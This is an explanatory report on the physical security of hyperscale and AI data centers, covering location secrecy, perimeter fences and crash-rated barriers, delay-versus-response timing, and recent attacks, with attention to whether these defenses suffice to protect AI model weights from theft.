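# Physical security of hyperscale data centers and its adequacy for AI model weights

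## What the physical defenses protect, and how the public knows about them

A hyperscale data center is a very large building, or a campus of buildings, that houses many thousands of servers along with the power and cooling they need. A hyperscaler is a company that runs cloud services on this scale, chiefly Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services (AWS). Physical security includes the fences, guards, doors, badge readers and cameras that keep unauthorized people away from the machines, and the rules on who may enter and what may leave. It matters even where cybersecurity is good, because someone standing at a server rack can try attacks that a remote attacker can't. AWS says its secure buildings should make attacks such as network tapping and theft less likely.

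Hyperscalers built these defenses to protect many customers' data and keep services running. Their buildings now also hold the weights of advanced AI models, the learned numbers that let a model work. RAND (2024), a US research organization, defines five security levels for protecting weights and argues that stopping the most capable thieves would take security well beyond what AI companies are on course to have. Whether a building designed for ordinary cloud customers is adequate for model weights depends partly on who controls the building, which may not be the company named on the cloud contract.

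### Who owns the building, and who answers for it

Hyperscalers own many of their sites and rent others. Bloomberg's *Amazon Data Center Tally Tops 900 Amid AI Frenzy, Documents Show* (2025) used internal documents to count more than 900 AWS facilities in over 50 countries. According to Transport Topics' *Amazon Data Center Count Surges Past 900 Sites*, more than 440 of them are colocation sites, where AWS rents space, power and cooling for its own servers in a building that another firm operates. Colocation accounts for roughly half of AWS's sites but, according to Bloomberg, only about a fifth of its computing power, so the typical rented site is much smaller than the typical campus.

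A newer group of companies, the "neoclouds", sells computing power mainly for AI. *The Infrastructure Behind AI* (2025), by the large colocation company Equinix, lists CoreWeave, Crusoe, Lambda Labs and Nebius among the leaders and says that all the firms on its list have a presence in Equinix data centers. Some neoclouds rent colocation space for their AI chips, according to the trade publication Capacity, while others own the land, the power connections and the buildings. CoreWeave, the largest, leases essentially all of its 49 data centers from third parties, according to the newsletter Measured AI's *Neoclouds*.

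Cloud contracts assign responsibility for physical security through what the industry calls the shared responsibility model. The provider is responsible for the facilities and hardware, and the customer for its own data, accounts and software settings. AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model* uses physical and environmental controls as the standard example of what a customer "fully inherits" from the provider. *Shared Responsibilities for Cloud Computing*, a Microsoft whitepaper (Simorjay, 2017), calls physical security the one responsibility that belongs wholly to the provider. Microsoft now applies the same division to AI services. It secures the infrastructure and the hosting of models, and customers are responsible for how they use the models.

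An AI developer that rents its computing power can encrypt its files and restrict its accounts, but it does not choose the guards or decide who gets a badge. For physical security, it relies on the provider's word and the provider's auditors. If the provider leases the building, the developer also relies partly on a landlord with whom it may have no contract. In colocation, by contrast, customers who rent a whole suite or hall usually secure it themselves, as a second perimeter inside the landlord's, according to *The data hall*, guidance from CPNI, a former British government security agency.

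### Deter, detect, delay, respond

The agency's successor, the National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), sets out the standard logic of physical defense in its *Data centre physical perimeter and building risks for owners*. A site should deter, detect and delay forcible attacks, such as theft or terrorism. A visibly strong site persuades some attackers to go elsewhere. Sensors, cameras and patrols reveal an attack as early as possible. Walls, locks and doors then slow the attacker so that people can respond before any loss occurs.

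Response is the fourth job, and the other three achieve little without it. If guards need ten minutes to reach an intruder after an alarm, the barriers the intruder still has to cross must hold for more than ten minutes. A strong fence that nobody watches doesn't help the guards arrive in time, because no alarm has gone off while the intruder is crossing it. An excellent camera also helps little if only one thin door lies beyond it.

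Operators publish more about detection than about response. AWS's *Data Center Controls* describes alarms that go immediately to security operations centers, which work around the clock and send out local teams. It gives no response times, which operators have good reason to keep private. A serious attack would also involve the police, whom the operator does not control. In Police1's *Protecting America's data centers is becoming a local policing challenge*, a policing veteran warns that the officer who answers the call may be learning of the facility's importance for the first time. This is one practitioner's concern and is not based on a survey of police forces.

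Data centers nest their barriers one inside another so that the failure of one does not expose the asset, a principle known as defense in depth. Microsoft describes outer and inner perimeters with increasing security at each level. If each of three barriers would let through one attempt in ten, and their failures were independent, only one attempt in a thousand would get through all three.

The second "if" matters most. An employee whose badge opens all three doors does not face three independent barriers, and neither does a thief who has stolen that badge. Operators therefore try to keep the layers separate for insiders too. According to AWS's *Infrastructure Layer*, permission to enter one layer does not include permission to enter the next, and staff must show a specific need for each.

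NPSA recommends a different model for espionage, with barriers, access control and detection starting as close to the asset as possible instead of at the fence. It emphasizes detection over delay because spies measure success differently from burglars, and it notes that measures close to the asset also help against insiders. This matters for model weights because guards can recover a stolen server from a burglar at the gate, but not a copy that a spy has already sent elsewhere. The theft may also go unnoticed, since the original is still in place.

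### Customer data, uptime and model weights

Much of what operators publish about security concerns keeping the machines running. AWS's Infrastructure Layer consists of backup power, cooling, fire suppression and similar equipment. AWS also keeps enough spare capacity for its remaining sites to carry the load of core applications when one data center fails. Most customers pay for this reliability, and it is no less important than secrecy, but these measures do not prevent theft. Among hostile acts, NPSA considers attacks that aim to acquire or degrade data more likely than attacks that aim to disrupt a service.

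In March 2026 Iranian drone strikes tested the parts of data center design meant to maintain uptime. The Associated Press, in *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026), reported direct hits on two AWS data centers in the United Arab Emirates and damage to a third in Bahrain. It noted that guards, fences and cameras are meant to keep out intruders, not missiles. AWS groups its data centers into "availability zones", which are physically separate and have their own power and networking. AWS said in September that it could not restore data held only in one of the Emirati zones, but that most customers had resumed work in other regions from backups or surviving copies, according to a statement quoted in Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers*. In Bahrain, the damage exceeded what even AWS's multi-zone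 services were designed to withstand, according to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026).

Model weights change the balance between uptime and secrecy. An AI model is a very large set of numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. RAND calls all of these learned parameters "weights." Producing them takes enormous computing power, large datasets and extensive research. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both from 2023.

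A thief can skip all of that. RAND argues that an attacker with stolen weights needs only two more things to run the model without its developer's restrictions or monitoring. One is computing power, which RAND estimated in 2024 to cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The other is the model's architecture, the structure the weights fit into, which RAND considers harder to keep secret than the weights and perhaps possible to infer from them. One complete copy of the weights is therefore enough, and the owner cannot take it back. RAND counts at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, and cites leaks at Meta and the French company Mistral.

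Two features of weights make them easier to defend. They are large, reaching terabytes (thousands of gigabytes) for the leading models, which makes unauthorized copying easier to notice or prevent. They are also a digital object that a company can keep on secured servers. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, contrast weights with research know-how, which exists in code, documents, conversations and people's heads. A well-guarded building can therefore protect weights far better than it can protect know-how.

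Keeping copies at several sites saved AWS's customers in the Gulf, but it makes theft more likely. Customers keep their data if any one copy survives, whereas a developer keeps its model weights secret only if no copy is stolen. Suppose that three sites each hold a full copy, and that each year every site has a 1 percent chance of losing its copy and a 1 percent chance of having it stolen, all independently. The chance of losing every copy is 0.01³, or one in a million. The chance that at least one copy is stolen is 1 − 0.99³, or about 3 percent, which is about three times the risk at a single site. These probabilities are invented, but whenever both are small, adding copies lowers the risk of losing the data and raises the risk of theft.

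Encryption and splitting reduce this trade-off but do not remove it. Google's *Protecting the world’s data with industry-leading security* describes how the company encrypts stored data, cuts it into chunks with random names and spreads the chunks over many machines and locations. A single disk from this system should be of little use to a thief. But the machines that run a model must together hold all of its weights in a form they can compute with, and a developer with many users will want such machines in several places.

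### How strong the public evidence is

Outsiders know these defenses mostly from material the operators wrote. The best evidence is the audit report, because an independent auditor has gone inside and checked the controls against a standard. According to AWS, auditors may review camera footage, watch entrances and hallways, test electronic locks and check how staff dispose of disks. Microsoft keeps its reports on a customer portal and publishes a list of the physical controls they cover. But operators usually release the full reports only under a non-disclosure agreement. The public can learn that an auditor looked at a control, but generally not which sites the auditor visited or what failures the auditor found.

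Court and planning records come next, since a company writes them for an authority and may face consequences for getting them wrong. Their coverage is limited, however, and a lawsuit brings out only what the parties dispute. Planning files can reveal more. Barnett and Wilson's *Changing hybrid threat to data centres* lists them, along with job adverts and satellite images, among the sources from which an attacker could learn a great deal about a site. For the same reason, NPSA advises owners to work with planning officials to keep sensitive details off public portals. If owners follow this advice, the files will show that a building exists and how big it is, but little about its physical defenses.

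Journalism is strongest when reporters obtain records that a company did not mean to publish. SourceMaterial's *Amazon’s hidden data centres* found 50 Amazon data centers in Germany in leaked records, while a public industry directory listed four. Such records are good evidence of the number and location of sites, but much weaker evidence of how well they are guarded. A reporter who visits can see the doors and guards directly, but only at one site, on one day, along a route the host has chosen.

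Whitepapers rank lower because the operator is describing itself, though they tend to be more exact than marketing pages. For example, AWS's *Nitro System security in context* specifies that authorized staff must pass two-factor authentication at least twice to reach a data center floor, a claim that a reader could in principle hold AWS to. But Simorjay's paper for Microsoft opens with a disclaimer of all warranties about its contents.

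Web pages and promotional tours are the weakest class of evidence and the easiest to find. In *Take a Digital Tour of an AWS Data Center*, Woolf shared videos and pictures and claimed that outside auditors test more than 2,600 standards and requirements a year, but did not say how many of those concern buildings.

An operator's own page can establish what the company claims in public and which controls it regards as normal, but not whether a particular site has those controls, whether they work, or how often they fail. AWS's *Perimeter Layer* acknowledges that the security features at the boundary vary "depending on the location". AWS's *Data Layer* says that servers can warn staff of attempts to remove data and that a breached server shuts itself off automatically, but it does not explain what counts as an attempt or how anyone has tested the mechanism. Omissions are just as hard to interpret,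 because an operator may leave out a control to protect it.

With those limits in mind, the published layers are still a useful map of a site. Google names six and AWS four.

| Part of the site | Google | AWS |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of location | No named layer | Environmental Layer |
| Outer boundary | 1. Property boundaries; 2. Secure perimeter | Perimeter Layer |
| Building | 3. Building access | Infrastructure Layer |
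| Monitoring | 4. Security operations center | No named layer; operations centers oversee all sites |
| Server floor | 5. Data center floor | Data Layer |
| Destruction of old disks | 6. Crusher room | Part of the Data Layer |

Google's six layers correspond only loosely to AWS's four. Google's boundary, perimeter, entrance and server floor are barriers that a visitor would cross in turn, but its operations center and crusher room are rooms with specific functions. AWS's Environmental Layer deals with floods, extreme weather and earthquakes, and would not slow an intruder. Google's higher layer count is therefore not evidence that its sites are more secure.

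## Keeping data center locations secret, and how far it works

An attacker has to know which building to go to before he can test its fences or guards. An operator can try to withhold the address, make the building look ordinary, or conceal what is inside. Google, Microsoft and AWS differ widely in how much of this they attempt.

### What each company tells the public

AWS has the strictest policy. It calls its locations "strictly confidential" and refers customers to the names of its regions, which indicate only a general area. One of its audit reports gives customers somewhat more detail. AWS says in a security FAQ that only employees and contractors with an approved need to be on site know the locations. It also long described its buildings as "nondescript". One customer's page, *Physical Security*, still praises AWS's "nondescript locations" and adds that AWS won't tell the customer where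 its own servers are. AWS's current overview mentions guards, fencing and intrusion detection but no longer uses the word "nondescript". The addresses remain confidential.

Microsoft still describes its data centers as "nondescript buildings" behind tall fences of steel and concrete, with exterior lighting around the clock. Anyone passing by can tell from such a fence that the building matters, so the plain walls can hide at most whose it is and what it does.

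Google is the most open about its locations. Google's *Discover where the internet lives* lists more than 50 towns, counties and wider areas where it has data centers or is developing them, but gives no street addresses. The first of the six security layers Google describes is "signage and fencing", but its *Frequently asked questions* rules out public tours. The company was once far more secretive. Boulton's *Google's Datacenters Come to Light* (2008) called its data centers "clandestine", but by then the trade site Data Center Knowledge had logged about 36 of them and another website had mapped them.

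ISO 27002, an international standard that gives guidance on security controls, also favors inconspicuous buildings. According to ISMS.online's *What Is Control 7.3?*, buildings should, where applicable, give minimal indication of their purpose and carry no obvious signs that they process information. Organizations should also keep maps of their confidential facilities away from unauthorized people. The qualifier "where applicable" allows exceptions such as Google's signs.

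Secrecy also has commercial motives. AWS wants to keep operational details from competitors, according to Transport Topics. A columnist at the trade publication DCD suspects that marketing is another motive, because withholding addresses makes the cloud seem less like a set of ordinary buildings. A company might keep the same secrets for these reasons alone, so whether secrecy improves security has to be assessed separately.

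### How locations become public

Companies announce many large sites themselves. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) counted more than 350 publicly announced projects since early 2021 for campuses that would each need over 100 megawatts (MW) of power. Records created for other purposes reveal more sites. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI data centers, explains in its *Methodology* how it combines such records.

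| Type of record | What it can reveal | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Planning and environmental permits | Number and size of backup generators, often also the owner, the address and building plans | Plans change, and many local governments publish little online |
| Tax agreements | The company behind a project and its terms with the local authority | Exist only where a developer sought a tax break |
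| Grid connection requests | How much power a new site wants | Show demand that a company expects, not what it uses |
| Satellite images | Construction progress, cooling equipment, generators, substations | Seldom show who uses the building |
| Thermal and video images from drones | Whether the site is running, and what cooling it has | Someone must fly near the site |
| Company announcements | Power capacity, chip numbers, partners | The company chooses what to reveal |

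Air quality permits are especially informative. Data centers keep diesel generators in case the grid fails. Because diesel exhaust pollutes the air, the operator normally has to apply for a permit that states the number and power of the generators it will install. Operators often size the generators to carry the whole site, so the permit also gives a rough idea of the site's peak demand. Epoch AI warns that this estimate is becoming less reliable, because many of the largest AI sites have much less backup power than their peak demand.

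One record often leads to another. A newspaper report alerted Epoch AI to Amazon data centers in Mississippi. Its researchers then searched satellite images of the county, noticed a large area of cleared land and recognized the buildings from an Amazon site they had already identified in Indiana. They found other Amazon and Microsoft sites by accident while looking for one of Meta's. Epoch AI (2026) cites a local utility's update on power requests and a filing for SpaceX's stock market listing among its sources for Colossus 2, SpaceX's AI data center in Tennessee.

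Leaks can reveal locations that public records leave out. On October 11, 2018, WikiLeaks published a "purported" internal Amazon document (Axios, *WikiLeaks outs Amazon's alleged data center locations*, 2018). The 20-page file, titled "Amazon Atlas", listed AWS sites as of late 2015 and named many of the landlords whose buildings AWS shared. The regional counts reported by DCD add up to 116 facilities, 38 of them in Northern Virginia. According to DCD, AWS had mostly kept this information secret or hidden it behind other company names. AWS declined to comment. Data Center Knowledge considered the list's accuracy unclear but wrote that, if real, it was the most detailed information on AWS data centers ever made public.

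The list was about three years old when it appeared and missed every region AWS had opened since. But addresses go out of date more slowly than most leaked secrets, because a company can't move a data center as easily as it can change a password. DCD later reported that Amazon's AI assistant, Q, had begun to leak data center locations in late 2023. The documents behind Bloomberg's 2025 count of more than 900 facilities were at least the third such leak.

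### Measuring a data center from above

Epoch AI can estimate a site's size as well as find it. Almost all the electricity that computers use turns into heat, and the heat has to leave the building through equipment that is usually visible from above. Epoch AI's researchers count the cooling units in a satellite image, measure their fans and use manufacturers' specifications to estimate how much heat each unit can remove. They then calculate:

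IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is the power available to the computing equipment. Dividing by cooling overhead corrects for heat from lighting and power supplies. The model estimated 210.5 MW of cooling capacity for a Google building in Nebraska with seven cooling towers. The cooling water flow listed in a permit for the same building converts to about 212 MW.

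The method doesn't always work so well. Epoch AI's first estimate for Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin was 1,500 MW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The researchers had mistaken one type of cooling equipment for another. They now compare several sources where they can. For each building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Texas, they had six estimates of total power, from 139 to 190 MW, and settled on 147 MW. Epoch AI expects about 80 percent of the IT power estimates in its database to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

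That margin is wide enough to affect the rankings. In September 2026 Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2 as the largest operating AI data center, at about 946 MW. By November, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), the New Carlisle campus in Indiana, which AWS runs for the AI developer Anthropic, had passed it with about 1,037 MW. A factor of 1.4 puts Colossus 2 between roughly 680 and 1,320 MW and New Carlisle between 740 and 1,450, so their order could easily be the reverse. The newsletter datacenterrichness, in *Data Centers 2026*, notes that the research firm SemiAnalysis ranks New Carlisle only fourth. The order makes no difference to an attacker, because the locations of both campuses are public, even though AWS has the strictest rule on secrecy among the operators.

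The larger weakness of Epoch AI's tracker is its coverage. It started with 13 American sites (*Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*) and had reached 86 sites by September 2026 (*AI data centers*). Epoch AI estimated in December that the tracker covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. Much of the rest is probably in sites below 100 MW, in countries with fewer public records, or in buildings that are hard to assess from outside. The standard AWS building, for example, has no obvious cooling fans outside but can house tens of thousands of Amazon's AI chips.

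### Whether secrecy is worth having

Cryptographers had a version of this argument long ago. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist and cryptographer, wrote that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy captures the system, so that only the key has to stay secret. Many people have to know a cipher's design, so it tends to leak, and replacing it is slow and expensive, while a key is easy to change.

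By this standard an address is a very poor secret, because builders, utility workers, planning officials and neighbors know it and the operator can't change it after a leak. A badge is much more like a key, since Microsoft can revoke one immediately. DCD's *Come on, you can't hide a data center* dismisses secrecy about locations on similar grounds. It calls obscurity a "dud strategy" in cybersecurity and says it should work no better for buildings. Its author recalls a spokesman who asked him to delete the name of a British site but let him keep enough clues for any reader to find it with a search engine.

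However, a data center can follow Kerckhoffs's rule without publishing its floor plan, because the rule is only against depending on secrecy. Secrecy also matters more for a building than for a cipher. A good cipher can defeat an attacker who knows exactly how it works, but walls and guards only delay an attacker, and one who knows the layout needs less time. NPSA therefore advises sites to make reconnaissance difficult. Hostile groups usually plan carefully because they may get only one chance, and a site can disrupt them by denying them information or by making it risky to collect.

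Plain buildings and unpublished addresses probably reduce casual attention from vandals, opportunistic thieves and curious people, though the effect is hard to measure. But NPSA also wants a site to deter attackers by looking strong, and a building that looks strong can't also look unimportant. Google's signs and Microsoft's tall fences make their sites less anonymous but more of a deterrent.

Secrecy also makes reconnaissance harder, but mostly for small sites. Before the documents behind Bloomberg's count surfaced, one commercial tracker put AWS's total at 449 data centers and another put it at 364, while the documents listed more than 900. The trackers may have defined a facility differently, but AWS had evidently hidden much of its network, especially the rooms it rents in other companies' buildings. Those rooms are harder to spot because they have no roof or substation of their own.

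A campus that draws hundreds of megawatts is hard to hide. San Diego draws about 800 MW on average, and a site on that scale needs a large substation, long rows of cooling equipment and years of construction in the open. Some free satellite images show the early stages. SemiAnalysis also sells satellite-based tracking to companies for purposes such as forecasting and business intelligence, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. States have their own ways to find sites, and AWS's confidentiality did not prevent the Iranian strikes on its Gulf data centers. Secrecy about location therefore works least well for the largest AI sites and against the most capable attackers.

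### Hiding the weights inside a known building

The location of model weights within a campus is much easier to keep secret than the location of the campus. Even a leading model's weights fit on a small number of drives, and moving them between halls requires no new substation or change to the roof. Epoch AI acknowledges that even a perfect analysis of a site may not reveal who uses it or how much of it they use, because deals between AI companies and cloud providers are often secret. Operators can also divide a campus among several customers. Google scatters the data it stores, which adds uncertainty about which disks hold particular data.

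Keeping a copy's location secret also comes closer to what Kerckhoffs wanted, which was a secret that the operator can change. If the location leaks, staff can move the copy, whereas they can't move the building.

Hiding which hall holds the model weights gives less protection as more halls run the model, and a popular model needs many copies. Suppose a hypothetical campus has 20 identical halls and an intruder can reach only one before the guards reach him. A random choice succeeds 5 percent of the time if one hall holds the weights, and half the time if ten do. Secrecy also does little against insiders. Engineers who assign work to the machines may know exactly which halls hold the model, and a technician they send to repair a server learns at least part of the answer.

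### What the public loses

People who live near a data center have reasons unrelated to security to know about it, since it may burn diesel beside their homes, draw on their water supply and compete for their electricity. Yet developers often ask local officials to sign nondisclosure agreements (NDAs) before discussing a project. The AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of Nondisclosure Agreements in Data Center Development Deals* reports that 25 of the 31 Virginia localities with an existing, approved or proposed data center had signed one, and argues that the agreements keep residents from making informed decisions.

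Microsoft gave up NDAs with local governments in March 2026. Its *Putting communities first* says the company had sometimes used them to protect commercial information and address early security considerations, but now puts openness with communities first. Google, Meta and Amazon defended their NDAs before a committee of Ohio legislators, according to Hoodline's *Microsoft ditches secret Ohio data center deals, leaves Big Tech squirming* (2026). In Wisconsin, a bill to ban such agreements stalled. Its sponsor said the ban was still necessary because Microsoft's pledge does not stop local governments from signing NDAs with other companies, according to Wisconsin Watch's *Local data center critics praise Microsoft's pledge to stop using NDAs* (2026).

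The same article gives evidence against the claim that large projects need this secrecy. Microsoft signed no NDA with Mount Pleasant, the Wisconsin village where it is building Fairwater. Epoch AI expects Fairwater to be the largest AI data center it tracks when the site is complete in 2028.

Location also matters to customers whose data must stay in a particular country, and DCD's columnist asks how they can be sure it does without an address. AWS answers that independent auditors check its buildings, and that letting customers tour them would expose other customers to strangers. The risk to other customers is a fair reason to refuse tours but a weaker reason to withhold an address, which gives nobody access to a server.

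Microsoft's new policy is a sensible compromise. The company promises to be open about its plans, but where the law allows, it will still try to keep detailed building designs and security controls out of public records. Residents can judge a project's noise, pollution and demand for water without knowing where the cameras point, and a capable attacker could obtain most of what residents need to know anyway. Local governments do not always withhold detailed designs, and Epoch AI's researchers have found blueprints in permit applications that anyone can download.

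## Fences, vehicle barriers and the outer boundary

An attacker can usually find a large AI campus, so its physical defense starts at the fence. The outer boundary has to keep vehicles away from the building and give guards early warning of people who come on foot. Google, Microsoft and AWS each describe their outer boundaries in a few lines, and some promise more than others.

### What the operators disclose

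Google gives the most specific list of perimeter measures. Signs and a fence mark the edge of the property. Inside that edge, Google has an anti-climb fence, a vehicle crash barrier, thermal and ordinary cameras, and guards who patrol around the clock. An anti-climb fence usually has a mesh too fine for fingers or toes to fit through. Thermal cameras detect heat instead of light, so a person stands out in the dark. Their fields of view overlap, so one failed camera doesn't necessarily leave a gap.

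Microsoft makes the broadest promise, telling customers on its assurance page that its steel and concrete fences cover "every inch of the perimeter". Everyone enters the campus through a defined access point, cameras monitor the gates, and bollards (short, strong posts) protect the outside of the building. Cameras also cover parking areas and perimeter doors, and Microsoft keeps the recordings for at least 90 days unless local law requires otherwise.

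A Microsoft blog post contains nearly the same sentence about fences but begins it with "Typically". That qualifier leaves room for a data center with one wall on a public street, which would contradict the unqualified version. Microsoft may have tightened its practice between the two texts, or it may have changed only the wording.

AWS makes the weakest commitment, listing guards, fencing and intrusion detection only as examples that apply "depending on the location". That is reasonable where AWS rents a few rooms in someone else's building and can't fence it. AWS is firmer about its entry gates, where security officers are on duty and supervisors watch both officers and visitors by camera. It does not mention vehicle barriers.

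A decade ago, Jerry Hunter, then AWS's vice president of infrastructure, was more forthcoming. In a conference talk reported in *Think your data center is more secure than the cloud?* (Darrow, 2015), he described three perimeters. The first was a fence that was either crash-rated or backed by Jersey barriers, the concrete sections that separate lanes on highways. The second was a wall around the cooling equipment, the switchboards and sometimes the generators, which engineers needed a badge and a PIN to pass. The third enclosed the servers. AWS often installed light-beam sensors between the perimeters.

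Hunter's account is the most detailed public description of an AWS boundary, but it is old, and AWS has added many sites since.

### What a crash rating means

To crash-rate a barrier, a test laboratory drives a truck into it at a set speed and measures how far the truck gets past it. The American standard, ASTM F2656, uses a 6,800 kg truck for its best-known ratings, M30, M40 and M50, which stand for impacts at 30, 40 and 50 miles per hour. A second code gives the penetration. P1 means that the front of the truck's load bed got no more than 1 meter past the barrier, P2 allows up to 7 meters and P3 up to 30. The international standard, ISO 22343, is similar, and its ratings record the vehicle's type, mass and speed, the angle of impact and the penetration.

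The barrier has to absorb the truck's kinetic energy:

E = ½ × mass × speed²

A vehicle's kinetic energy grows with the square of its speed. A 6,800 kg truck carries about 0.6 million joules (MJ) at 30 mph and about 1.7 MJ at 50 mph. A sharp bend in the approach road can therefore do as much good as a stronger barrier. If it forces a driver to slow from 50 to 30 mph, it reduces the truck's energy by 64 percent before the truck reaches the barrier.

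None of the three companies gives a rating in its public description of the perimeter. Google's crash barrier should stop "a fully loaded truck", according to ServeTheHome's *The 6 Layers of Google GCP Data Center Security*, an account of a video that Google released. Without a weight and a speed, that could mean anything from 0.6 to 7.4 MJ. The upper figure is roughly the energy of a 29,500 kg vehicle, from ASTM F2656's heavy goods class, at 50 mph.

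Hunter's two options for AWS were not equivalent either. A crash-rated fence has stopped a known vehicle at a known speed in a test. Highway engineers developed Jersey barriers mainly to redirect cars that hit them at a shallow angle, and how well a row of them stops a truck head-on depends heavily on how they are anchored. Operators have a good reason to keep exact ratings private, since an attacker could use them to choose a large enough truck, but without them the public can't tell a strong barrier from a weak one.

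### Why distance from the building matters

A truck can carry far more explosive than a person can, so the main purpose of a vehicle barrier is to preserve standoff distance, the gap between the building and the nearest point a hostile vehicle can reach. Under the usual scaling rule for explosions in the open, if that distance doubles, a charge must be eight times as large to produce the same peak pressure at the building.

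The penetration that a barrier's rating allows must be subtracted from the barrier's distance to the building. In a hypothetical case where a barrier with a P1 rating stands 40 meters from the wall of a data center, a truck of the tested weight and speed stops at least 39 meters from the wall. The same truck may stop only 10 meters away if the barrier has a P3 rating, even though that barrier also passed its test.

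Standoff distance depends on how much land is available. A new campus on open ground can usually set its fence well back from its buildings, while a colocation building on a city street may have only a sidewalk between its wall and the traffic. The owner of the city building has to rely more on the strength of the wall, or on the city to close or narrow the road.

### Delay against response

A fence only delays an intruder on foot, and the delay helps only if guards know they need to come. Suppose, using invented numbers, that guards arrive five minutes after an alarm. The intruder takes half a minute to cross the fence, one minute to reach the building, two to get through the outer door and three to get through the door to the server floor, for a total of 6.5 minutes.

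| Invented case | Total delay (minutes) | Delay left after the alarm (minutes) | When the guards arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm as the intruder starts on the fence | 6.5 | 6.5 | 1.5 minutes early |
| Alarm only once the outer door is open | 6.5 | 3 | 2 minutes late |
| Same door alarm, but a fence that takes 3 minutes to cross | 9 | 3 | 2 minutes late |
| Same door alarm, but an inner door that takes 6 minutes | 9.5 | 6 | 1 minute early |

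The third case is the one to avoid. The new fence holds six times as long, but the guards are just as late as before because the extra delay comes before the alarm. Either a sensor on the original fence or a stronger inner door, which adds delay after the alarm, would have solved the problem.

Sensors sometimes miss people. If the fence sensor in the first case misses one intruder in ten, that intruder is in the second case and beats the guards. AWS has entrance alarms that go off when someone forces a door or holds it open. These are a sensible fallback, but they may alert the guards late.

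Guards have less time to protect equipment outdoors. At the same invented site, a saboteur could reach a generator in the yard in only 1.5 minutes, and even with an alarm at the fence, the guards would arrive 3.5 minutes too late. For them to arrive in time, the fence alone would have to delay the saboteur for more than four minutes. This is a good argument for a second wall around power and cooling equipment, like the one Hunter described.

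For rooms that hold classified intelligence, US rules limit how long responders may take to answer an alarm.

### Attacks and plots

#### The 2021 plot in Virginia

In April 2021 the FBI arrested Seth Aaron Pendley, a Texan who planned to blow up an AWS data center in Virginia. According to the US Justice Department, he hoped to disable about 70 percent of the internet and tried to get plastic explosives from an undercover FBI employee posing as a supplier. He had drawn a map of a data center with routes in and out, so AWS's policy of keeping its locations confidential had not stopped him from choosing a target. He pleaded guilty and was sentenced to ten years in prison.

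Pendley's plot never tested the site's boundary, because someone who had seen his posts on a militia forum alerted the FBI months earlier. If he had gone ahead, a fence and vehicle barriers could have kept his explosives farther from the building, and cameras could have given guards some warning. His hope of disrupting the internet was unrealistic, because AWS keeps spare capacity for the loss of a data center.

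#### The substation in Arizona

Data centers also depend on equipment beyond their own fences. Prosecutors say a 23-year-old man entered a fenced-off substation in Mesa, Arizona, on June 21, 2026, and caused an explosion and fire while trying to put a homemade bomb on a circuit breaker (Fox 10 Phoenix, *Man accused of causing explosion at Mesa SRP substation*). The substation belongs to the utility SRP and powers a nearby data center, and the damage came to about $148,000. A grand jury has indicted the man, and his trial is set for March 2027.

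The suspect burned himself and called 911, according to KJZZ's *AZ man faces 5 felony charges* (2026). If the prosecutors are right, the fence did not delay him long enough for anyone to stop him, much like the fence in the example of the generator in the yard. The data center's operator could have done little about it because the utility controls the substation's fence, but the operator does control its own backup power. Neither outlet reported an outage at the data center.

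#### Drone strikes in the Gulf and Russia

No fence could have protected AWS's data centers in the Gulf from the Iranian drone strikes of March 1, 2026, which knocked out two of the three availability zones in its United Arab Emirates (UAE) region. The strikes were the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider, according to the Uptime Institute, as cited in Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. AWS reported structural damage, power loss and water damage from fighting the fires on its status page, which is quoted in The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services* (2026).

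In Bahrain, a drone strike close to an AWS facility damaged its infrastructure. Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed they targeted the site because AWS hosts US military work there. AWS declined to comment, so the only evidence for this motive is the Guards' own claim.

Vehicle barriers keep vehicles at a standoff distance, but drones fly over them. The relevant defense was AWS's spare capacity at other sites. However, the zones of an AWS region all lie within 100 kilometers of one another so that data can move between them quickly, according to the Associated Press. That distance protects the other zones from a fire or truck bomb at one site, but a military drone campaign can reach all of them.

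AWS advised customers to leave its Bahrain region after the first zone there was damaged in March. Most did so before a second zone went down in April, which used up the spare capacity and took the whole region offline, according to Reuters' *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. By September AWS had "exhausted every option" for restoring data that customers had not moved in time, according to Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026). AWS plans its next update on Bahrain for early 2027, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026).

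Several large UAE banks had outages at the same time as AWS, but The National could not establish that the damage at AWS had caused them. Reuters cited a person familiar with the situation who said the AWS outages had affected some banking operations. Reuters also reported that the UAE is revising its plans for a major AI data center project and may spread the facilities out, put them underground or build them to resist blasts. These measures address attacks from the air, which fences do not stop.

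Yandex, Russia's largest internet company, has apparently suffered similar attacks. Ukrainian drones struck three of its data centers in October 2026 and disrupted email, payments and navigation, according to reports summarized in Mint's *Decoded*. The sites housed three supercomputers with Nvidia chips, which Russia would find hard to replace. One strike took parts of a 63 MW campus in Kaluga offline (Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia*), and another hit a site in Vladimir (DCD's *Third strike on Yandex data center in Russia*). The evidence for these strikes is weaker than for those in the Gulf, where AWS itself confirmed the damage.

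#### Violence away from the site

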